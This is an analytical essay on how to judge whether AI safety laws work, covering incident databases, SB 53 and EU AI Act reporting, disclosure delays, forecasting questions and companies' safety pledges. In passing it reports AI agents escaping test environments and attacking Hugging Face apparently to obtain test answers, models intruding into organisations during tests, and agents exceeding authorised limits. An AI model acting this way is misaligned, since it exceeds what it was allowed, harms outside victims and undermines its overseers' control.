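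The system received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 7,000 a month four decades later. Yet no major American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Reporting doesn't fully explain this safety record, because cockpit warning systems also improved a great deal, and some of the extra reports came from extra flights. NASA also warns that voluntary reports don't show how common a problem is. Still, reports rose for decades while deaths fell, so a rising count of AI incidents is not by itself evidence that a law is failing.

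Aviation regulators can welcome more incident reports because they can check them against the number of crashes. An airliner crash is almost impossible to hide, and investigators examine every one. AI has no equally complete count of serious harms. When a chatbot gives a patient bad medical advice, the patient may never learn that it was wrong.

### Four counts and what they leave out

Two public collections of AI incidents draw on news reports. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database, while software finds and classifies the entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. California and the EU instead require developers to report incidents to officials.

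| Source | What counts | Who reports | Latest total | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near misses in which AI allegedly played a part | Volunteers and editors, using news stories | Incident numbers up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 | Anything journalists don't find out |
| OECD monitor | Incidents, plus "hazards" that could plausibly lead to harm | Software that scans the news | About 17,629 in mid-September 2026 | Anything journalists don't find out |
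| California, under SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | Developers must; members of the public may | None on the state's reporting page; annual summaries begin in 2027 | Every individual report |
| EU, under the AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving models with systemic risk | The models' providers | At least one, which the Commission confirmed in September 2026 | The reports and, in that case, the filing date |

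Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026. Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 lists 108, and the gap in the database's numbering implies 109 for the three months in between. The count therefore rose by more than a third in one quarter, but not all of the added incidents were recent. One is a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. At least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton noticed manipulated election videos there and then worked back through older local coverage. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the database's staff researched.

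Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. This longer trend is also very weak evidence about any law, because AI use and press interest both grew quickly in those years. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals for past years keep changing. Anyone who settles a question with this database should count incidents by the date they happened and name the day the total will be read.

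The OECD's total is more than ten times larger, mostly because its software counts things that aren't accidents. On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of advanced AI, and the monitor lists their statements as two separate hazards. It also lists a plea for urgent regulation by the UN's human rights chief. So a successful campaign for an AI law would raise the hazard count before the law passed. The OECD points out that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share also falls when journalists write more about other AI topics, such as AI companies' stock prices.

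California has the opposite problem, because its definition is very narrow. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The National Law Review also lists unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but only as an event that can lead to death or injury.

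This definition failed its first big test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The state's attorney general has announced an investigation anyway. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

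The office says in its defence that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A narrow definition does reduce the work of reporting, and it lets a small staff read everything that arrives. But a report to California needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain statement and whether the company was using the model internally, so a wider definition would add very little work for developers. Arnold and Llerena also object that the fourth category is circular, because a company has to work out whether an incident reveals a higher risk of catastrophe before it owes the state the information that would help anyone work that out. Their argument is convincing for short notices like these, but less so for long investigations.

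The law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary with anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page where developers and the public submit reports, gives no totals.

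The first summary could easily show zero incidents whether or not companies are reporting what they should, so a zero should hardly change anyone's opinion of SB 53. The head of the state assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

A legal count therefore needs one more term:

reported incidents = true incidents × share the law covers × share of those that companies report

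Suppose 100 incidents happen each year, the law covers 2% of them, and companies report every one of those. The count is 2. Lawmakers then widen the definition to cover 40%, and companies report only half of those. The count rises to 20, even though companies now report a smaller share of the incidents they are required to. California's figures may soon have a similar break. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now wants a stronger version of a law it had opposed. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence for later laws, and they think the state still has to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

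The EU's definition is broader in some ways. It covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that took over a German wiki. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that a dormant wiki full of messages between AI agents doesn't obviously fit any part of the definition.

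Hennis, who works for a compliance consultancy, suggests that OpenAI could risk reporting an unclear case because, under the code of practice it has signed, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. If so, a company that reports unclear cases will have a worse record than one that reads the law narrowly. The protection is much weaker than the one pilots get, since the AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules. The code asks developers to consider near misses when they assess risks but requires them to report only serious incidents, so the near-miss count, which is the one most like aviation's, stays inside the companies.

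The AI Office could still compile a second list of incidents, from sources other than the developers, to compare with company reports. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people who work with AI providers and another channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The public can use a complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models. If the Office published the share of serious incidents it first heard about from someone other than the developer, outsiders could estimate how much companies leave out.

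### Who found out first, and how long did it take?

Several incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to their test. In another, three of Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during security tests that the company had wrongly left connected to the internet. The third incident involved the German wiki. In October, EU commissioner Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. Punto Informatico reports that agents attacked European, Australian and American sites.

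The number of incidents here is unclear. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which most people would call one incident. Anthropic's tests could count as one incident or three. Uuk reports that the Commission itself had to ask the two companies for a number. Dates are less ambiguous than totals, and they are closer to what a reporting law is supposed to change.

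| Incident | When it began | Who made it public first | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 July | The victim, on 16 July | 5 days |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | April | The developer, on 30 July | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI's agents and the German wiki | May | Journalists, in early September | More than 3 months |

The start dates for the first two cases come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and from Anadolu Agency.

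The first delay to measure is between an incident and its detection. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, at least 41 days before the attack. OpenAI was either nine days late or had six weeks' warning, depending on what counts as detecting an incident. The outside researchers OpenAI invited in couldn't settle this because the company limited them to activity from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well it had investigated the problem.

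SB 53's deadline has the same weakness, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. A company that is slow to recognise an incident gets more time to report it. Counting from the event itself is better, since outsiders can often date it from the victim's records.

The next measure is how long a company takes to tell an authority. The Indian Express reported that the Commission heard about both July cases before the public did. OpenAI made its public statement on Hugging Face on 21 July, one day after tracing the attack, so it would have comfortably met California's deadline if the law had applied. A legal duty to report would probably have mattered more in the German wiki case. Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode for weeks before saying anything publicly, and the Commission hasn't said when it received the company's report.

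If a regime is working, developers should usually be the first to disclose what their own models did. Of these three cases, a victim disclosed one first, a developer another, and a news agency the third. On the accountability view, the wiki case is the worst, because the public learned of it only through the press. The Hugging Face case is more forgivable. KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and a victim with decent security will often notice an attack of that size before the developer of the attacking model does.

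Recurrence may be the most useful measure, since incident reports exist mainly to stop the same thing from happening again. OpenAI's agents took over somebody else's site in May and attacked another company in July. This resembles the case of the two airliners in 1974, except that both AI incidents involved the same company. Whether Anthropic's case also counts as a recurrence depends on how narrowly one defines the failure. Its cause was different, but in both companies' cases a model under test got into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic went public nine days after OpenAI did. OpenAI's statement may have prompted Anthropic to check its old tests, though the dates alone aren't enough to establish this. If it did, OpenAI's disclosure alerted another company to the problem, whereas United's warning didn't alert TWA. Another such intrusion in 2027, after OpenAI had paused some of its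 training to improve security, would be a worse sign than the first.

All of these delays look too short for recent incidents because the slowest disclosures haven't happened yet, and some never will. An average of OpenAI's known cases in August 2026 would have included only Hugging Face, which became public in five days. A month later, it would have included a case that took more than three months. The AI Incident Database's page on the gap between each incident and its first published report has the same bias. The remedy is to wait at least six months after the end of a year before judging how quickly companies disclosed that year's incidents.

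### Counting only severe harm

Another way to avoid the reporting problem is to count only deaths, serious injuries and very large losses. These are hard to hide, so the share reported stays close to 100% before and after a law, and the count follows the true number. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that could help. It uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's entries and shows how severe the harm was.

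People can still disagree about whether AI caused the harm. The database includes a mass shooting that ChatGPT allegedly helped someone plan and a suicide in which OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene. The deaths are not in dispute, but courts may take years to decide what part the chatbot played, if they ever do.

The larger difficulty is that the worst harms are rare. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose that without regulation, AI would cause one such event every five years on average. If the events are independent and equally likely at any time, the chance of none in a given period is e^(−m), where m is the expected number. Over two years m is 0.4, so the chance of no such event is e^(−0.4), or about 67%, even if regulation does nothing.

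If regulation halved the risk, the chance of two quiet years would be e^(−0.2), or 82%, compared with 67% if it had no effect. The likelihood ratio is 82/67, or about 1.2, so two quiet years would raise someone's belief that regulation had halved the risk from 50% to 55%. Even ten quiet years would raise it only to 73%. Two years without a disaster are therefore almost no evidence that the law works or that it was unnecessary.

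A disaster would be stronger evidence, but not overwhelming. The chance of at least one in two years is 33% without the law's effect and 18% with it, so a disaster would lower the estimate from 50% to 35%. People would probably react much more strongly than that. (The calculation also assumes a constant risk, which is doubtful when the models and the number of people using them change every few months.)

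### Incidents per what?

If AI use triples and a law makes each hour of use half as dangerous, the number of incidents still rises by 50%. Aviation statistics avoid this problem by measuring accidents per flight. AI regulators could measure incidents per user, per request or per hour of agent work, but these rates can move in opposite directions. Someone who asked a chatbot ten questions a day in 2024 might now leave an agent running all night, so incidents per user could rise while incidents per hour fall.

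Harm from agents is probably best measured per hour of agent activity. For the incidents of 2026, those would have to be hours of testing and training, because customers weren't involved. The companies have these figures but mostly keep them private. A regulator that relied on them would also have to check that developers weren't lowering their incident rates by running millions of hours of trivial tasks in which nothing could go wrong.

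On the innovation view, the accident rate is a fairer measure than the total, because a technology that helps three times as many people will cause some extra accidents. On the risk-prevention view, the total matters more as the possible harm gets larger. If one accident could kill millions of people, lowering the risk per hour of use isn't enough when hours of use grow faster than the risk falls, because the overall chance of an accident still rises.

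### Two questions about intrusions

The first question measures how quickly developers disclose what their models did. If the same rules had applied to the three cases in the table above, the answer would have been No, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack within ten days but the other two cases took months to be disclosed. A forecaster might give Yes a 60% chance if reporting laws are succeeding and 25% if they are failing. If she started with even odds that the laws are succeeding, a Yes would raise her probability of success to 71% and a No would lower it to 35%.

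> Will developers publicly disclose more than half of AI intrusions within 30 days of their start, counting those that begin in 2027 and become public by 30 June 2028? An intrusion counts if a model that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI was training or testing gained access to another organisation's computer system without permission. All such access during one test or training run counts as one intrusion, which starts with the first access. To disclose an intrusion, the developer must say publicly that its own model was responsible, but it need not be the first to publish. A confidential report to an authority does not count. A disclosure counts as late if the start date is too vague to show that the developer met the 30-day limit. The answer comes from statements by developers, victims and public authorities or, if these do not settle the matter, from reports by two independent news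 organisations. The question is void if fewer than three intrusions qualify.

The second question is whether California will repair its definition. OpenAI's proposal is a useful test of the wording. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, which is not the same as requiring them to report those incidents to the state. If the chance of a Yes is 50% for a regime that learns from its failures and 25% for one that doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 2. After a Yes, forecasters should expect California's incident count to rise and not compare it with earlier years.

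> In 2027, Pacific time, will California enact a law or adopt a binding regulation that requires frontier developers to report to a state body when a model under training or testing gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computer system, even if the access causes no injury? The law or regulation must be enacted or adopted in 2027 but can take effect later. Voluntary reporting, a duty only to monitor models, and a duty that applies only when losses exceed $1 million do not count. A later court ruling or federal law that blocks the duty does not change the answer. The answer is Yes if California's statutes and regulations, as published by 31 January 2028, show such a duty, and No otherwise.

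## Do AI companies behave differently because of the rules?

It is easier to see how a company prepares a model for release than to count how often the model fails. Several laws now require developers to take steps that anyone can check online, some of them on the day a model is released.

| Conduct | Who requires it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework, which sets out how the company manages severe risks | California, for developers with revenue above $500 million; New York from 2027 | Whether it is online, and what each new version changed |
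| Publishing a report with each new model | California | Whether the report came out by release day |
| Outside testing before release | The EU code of practice, with exceptions, for companies that sign it | Whether the model report names the testers and gives their results |
| A channel for whistleblowers | California, for the same large developers | Whether the company has one, but not whether employees trust it |
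| Independent audits | Illinois, under its law SB 315, from 2028 | Whether an auditor has reported, and who chose the auditor |

Outside testing has the weakest legal basis. California requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a model, so a company that used none can comply by saying so. Companies that sign the EU code, a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, commit to more, but signing is voluntary.

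### Two report cards

Two groups regularly grade companies on conduct like this. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from the Stanford University research centre CRFM, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, data and business practices. The mean score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in the latest edition, from December 2025.

Much of that fall comes from changes to the index. In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four the mean would have been about 50, so they account for roughly half of the drop. But companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report on themselves, compared with 74% the year before. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped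 submitting reports.

A high score means that a company explained itself well. IBM came top with 95, which doesn't make its models the safest in the world, and a developer that described in full how its model had failed every safety test would also score well. (Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, disclose that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.)

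The *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks more directly at severe risk. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale dangers from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. No company scored above a C+, and three failed.

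Small changes in these grades don't mean much. OpenAI fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C, but its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+ on the institute's scale. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military work. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face or anything the companies did in response.

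This index also rewards disclosure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got their best grade for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, meaning how prepared they are to control systems that match or exceed human abilities. A company also earns credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Someone with the innovation view might count that endorsement against the company. The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true.

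### Does signing the EU code change anything?

Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole EU code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. All of these companies have to obey the AI Act whether or not they signed. The Future of Life Institute has graded six of them on safety.

| Company | EU code | Grade, December 2025 | Grade and score, July 2026 |
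|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Signed | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Signed, as Google | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Refused | D | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Signed one chapter | D | F (0.65) |
| Mistral | Signed | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The four full signatories average 1.82, and the other two average about 1. This difference doesn't show that the code changed their behavior, because companies chose whether to sign, and a company that already followed most of the code gave up very little by signing. Signing is also one of the 37 indicators, which accounts for part of the gap.

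Changes in the companies' grades are more informative, and they don't suggest that the code worked. Between December and July, no signatory's grade rose, but Meta, which hadn't signed, improved its grade. The reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework. California had required such a framework since January, so if a rule improved Meta's conduct, it may well have been California's.

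Mistral signed the whole code but came last in the reviewers' ranking. The reviewers want it to publish a full safety framework, but the code only requires a company to send its framework to the AI Office and to publish a summary where that would help to assess or reduce risk. So either Mistral has a decent framework that outsiders can't see, or signing the code has required almost no change from it. The AI Office could clear this up by publishing a list of the companies that have sent in a framework.

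### Before and after a duty begins

Following the same company over time avoids the problem that careful companies choose to sign. The obvious date for a before-and-after comparison is 1 January 2026, when California's law took effect, though many of these practices are older than the laws. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Crediting regulation with every framework that exists in 2026 would therefore overstate its effect.

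The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. This timing is fairly good evidence that the rules affected what companies write.

A better test would compare two things that the same company could disclose, only one of which the law requires. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, but none of the laws discussed here requires them to tell the public how large a model is. Stanford CRFM found companies secretive about both in 2025, and Google, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI scored zero on basic information about the model. If the scores for training data rise a lot by the end of 2027 and the scores for model information stay the same, the law would be the likelier explanation, because companies becoming more open in general would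 have raised both. The comparison only works if the Stanford team doesn't change the relevant indicators.

### When has a company broken its word?

California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so it matters what the frameworks promise, and this is often unclear. In an earlier version of its framework, Google DeepMind described protections that "may" be applied. OpenAI wrote that if a model became critically dangerous, it would "focus" its efforts on solving the problem. Anthropic promised enough security to make it "unlikely" that non-state attackers could steal a model, but didn't say whether that meant a 40% chance or a 1% chance.

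A forecasting question can reduce some of this vagueness by defining its terms. A commitment is an action that a company's published policy says it "will" or "shall" take, or that it "commits to", as a condition for continuing to develop or release a model or for keeping it secure. A company reneges if it formally withdraws or weakens the commitment, or fails to carry it out. Evidence of failure must come from the company, a reliable news outlet, an official body or a recognised auditor. If the wording is ambiguous, whoever settles the question uses the reading most favourable to the company.

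Under the lenient reading, Anthropic would have reneged on its promise about theft only if credible reports showed that its leaders thought theft was not unlikely and then made no attempt to improve security. A company could have poor security for years without counting as having reneged, but a Yes would be very hard to dispute.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test case for the definition. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

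PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Almost everyone, including Anthropic's critics and GovAI, understood this as a commitment. But the phrase doesn't contain "will", "shall" or "commit", so someone who read it literally when judging whether Anthropic reneged would find that there was no commitment to break.

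In another defense of Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving an employee's personal view, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. On the most charitable reading, Anthropic therefore didn't break a promise by revising the policy.

This argument is too broad, because nearly every company policy can be revised, and a definition that excused every revision would never count a withdrawal. The sensible ruling is that Anthropic openly withdrew a commitment and didn't violate one that was in force. Withdrawals and violations should be separate questions. On the accountability view, an announced and explained withdrawal is much better than a secret breach, but on the risk-prevention view, the public loses the same protection either way.

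Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also preferred flexible responses over a single trigger that would stop all training. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

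The argument about competition has some force. If the most careful company stops and the others don't, the main result could be that less careful companies build the most powerful models. But a promise that depends on competitors is very hard to check, because someone has to judge how far behind they are and how careful they are. And if every company makes its caution depend on the others, none has to act first. Anthropic wasn't alone, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause.

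A law could solve that problem by binding all the companies at once, so these withdrawals are better evidence against relying on voluntary pledges than against regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly says that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement.

California's approach could even weaken companies' commitments faster. If the state can sue a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers will want the framework to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pledge less than eight weeks after the California law took effect. It gave other reasons, and the timing doesn't prove that the law was the cause, but companies that take the law seriously will probably write vaguer frameworks.

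A question about such a policy should also name the version, because these policies can change often. The changelog of Anthropic's policy lists four more revisions between February and 8 July 2026.

### What made companies stop in 2026?

Although they had weakened their pledges, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed some of their work in 2026.

| When | What happened | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
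| June | Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5; OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners | A government order and a government request |
| August | OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks | Its models' intrusions during tests |
| September | OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models | Agents that got past internet controls or probed government sites (reports differ) |
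| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | Internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| November | Anthropic postponed training its next model until January | A wish to improve security and alignment, according to Anthropic |

The accounts of August and September come from Axios, Anthropic's post of 31 August, the Press Trust of India, the Associated Press and Reuters.

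No AI safety law directly required any of this. The June cases come closest to regulation, but the order to Anthropic relied on export controls, and OpenAI was responding to a request.

The August pauses followed incidents, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test result. Anthropic's decision in November is harder to classify. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, ruled out a security incident as the cause. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety, security and monitoring work, and more than 100 others are due to join them. No regulator asked for either of these expensive measures.

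Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also claims that Anthropic has paused all new frontier releases until it gets better at flagging misuse. Freedom Bunker is a partisan site, and the summary Amodei posted mentions only the training delay, so a forecaster shouldn't count a release pause without a better source.

Slowing down alone in November seems inconsistent with Anthropic's statement in February that unilateral restraint makes no sense while competitors race ahead. The company could probably accept a six-week delay but not an open-ended pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Amodei as still calling a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

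Reputation may also explain some of this conduct. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Zvi, a blogger who covers AI weekly, quotes this account in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite the practice mainly because they want the job.

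Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more suspicious and doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the delay. A newly listed company wants to look responsible, but its investors dislike delays, so the timing doesn't show what motivated the decision.

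A legal duty should produce similar conduct at every company it covers, so these cases can be checked against companies under the same law that acted differently. Google is subject to the same rules as OpenAI and Anthropic, and according to Freedom Bunker it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. So the rules did not force anyone to slow down that autumn. They may still have had an indirect effect, because the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August and a company that expects an investigation has a reason to change its conduct before one begins. How much the rules contributed to such a change is part of the general problem of establishing cause.

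Questions about pauses also need to specify a minimum length for the pause. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that by the day Anthropic listed its shares, OpenAI had released a successor to the model it shelved. The question "Will OpenAI shelve a frontier model in 2026?" would have resolved as Yes, even though customers had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, within two months.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It isn't legally enforceable. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed it but warned that the public could be at risk if even one company backs away from a voluntary commitment. He wants Congress to make testing compulsory.

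The accord allows a useful comparison with Illinois, where audits become compulsory in 2028. If most of the signatories have hired an independent auditor and published something about the results by the end of 2027, the Illinois law will change little at those companies. If they wait until 2028, it would be reasonable to conclude that they needed the law to make them act.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made some progress on a related promise, their September pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic already has such evaluators, according to InfoCom, and Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has announced it is allowing "at least some form" of them. No law required this either. Voluntary commitments can change what companies do, but how much access OpenAI gives its evaluators matters more than whether it has any.

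### Is it only paperwork?

Critics say that companies comply on paper and carry on as before. A forecaster can test this by looking for decisions that a company changed because of its safety framework. If a company has released 20 models under its framework and has never delayed a release, added a safeguard or moved money to safety work because of it, the framework probably isn't affecting how the company behaves.

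The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found reasons to suspect that some companies' safety frameworks have little effect on their decisions. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed danger threshold to a decision about release. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a release without executives' agreement. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The fuller frameworks of 2026 sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. A law that only requires companies to follow frameworks with these gaps is also weak.

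The charge is more convincing against xAI than against OpenAI. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own tests, so its testing sometimes changes decisions. But this is little evidence that the law changed OpenAI's behavior, since OpenAI was running such tests years before California required it to publish anything.

Whistleblower channels are especially easy to have on paper. The reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and Zvi complained in *AI #190* that it hadn't given a good explanation. Companies dismiss people for many reasons and often can't discuss them, so this isn't evidence of retaliation. Still, an employee with a safety concern will pay more attention to those dismissals than to the wording of a policy. An anonymous staff survey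 would be a much better indicator than the policy, and a regulator could require one.

So far, companies seem to be complying largely on paper. They improved the documents that the rules required but weakened their pledges to stop, which no law protected. Companies did slow down later in 2026, but mostly after something had gone wrong. Supporters of the laws could fairly reply that California's is less than a year old and that the EU has had enforcement powers for only four months.

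### Two questions about conduct

The first question is about outside testing because a company can't produce that with a few days of writing. A forecaster might put the chance of a Yes at 60% if the rules are changing what companies do, and at 30% if they are changing only what companies publish. If the forecaster initially considered these two explanations equally likely, a Yes would raise the probability that companies are changing what they do from 50% to 67%, and a No would lower it to 36%.

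> Will at least 80% of the flagship models that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI release in the United States in 2027 have a public report on outside testing by the end of release day, Pacific time? The report must name an outside organisation that tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release and describe at least one result of that testing. A flagship is a general-purpose model that the company describes at release as its most capable so far. Release day is the first day on which any member of the public can use the model, free or paid. Government bodies count as outside organisations, but companies that the developer owns or controls do not. The answer will be based on the companies' websites and public web archives as of 31 January 2028. The question is void if these companies release fewer than five flagships in the United States in 2027.

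The second question uses the definition of reneging but covers only withdrawals, which anyone can check by comparing two documents. If the chance of a Yes is 35% when the regime is succeeding and 65% when it is failing, someone who starts with a 50% estimate of success should lower it to 35% after a Yes. After a No, they should raise it to 65%. These figures fit the risk-prevention view, and someone who thinks the frameworks are already too strict would want different ones.

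> Will Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI remove or weaken a stop condition in any safety framework it publishes on severe risks, whether voluntary or required by law, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, Pacific time? A stop condition is a statement, in the version in force at the start of 1 January 2027, that the company "will", "shall" or "commits to" delay or stop the training, internal use or release of a model unless a stated safeguard or test result is in place. Replacing such words with "may" or "aims to", or making the condition depend on what competitors do, counts as weakening it. Moving a condition to another published framework without weakening it does not count, nor does breaking a condition without changing the text. Three judges, named before the question opens, will compare the archived versions and decide by majority by 31 January 2028, reading doubtful wording in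 the company's favour. The question is void if none of the five companies has a stop condition on 1 January 2027.

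## Does regulation entrench large firms or slow useful innovation?

Even if compliance is mostly paperwork, it can change the market, because a large company can spread the cost over many more customers than a small one can. People with the innovation view therefore worry that AI rules will protect the biggest companies from competition. They also worry that useful products will arrive late or not at all.

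Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares in percent. It runs from close to 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

If a law drives out the smallest firm and the other three absorb its customers in proportion to their size, their shares become 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%, and the index rises to about 3,580. It would rise to 3,800 if all those customers went to the largest firm. Under the 2010 American merger guidelines, a market was highly concentrated if its index was above 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered that threshold to 1,800.

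Because the index squares each firm's market share, it depends mostly on the biggest firms. A hundred start-ups with 0.01% of the market each have 1% in total. If a law put them all out of business, an index of 3,000 would rise by only about 60 points, so measuring the effect on start-ups requires counting them separately.

### Which market?

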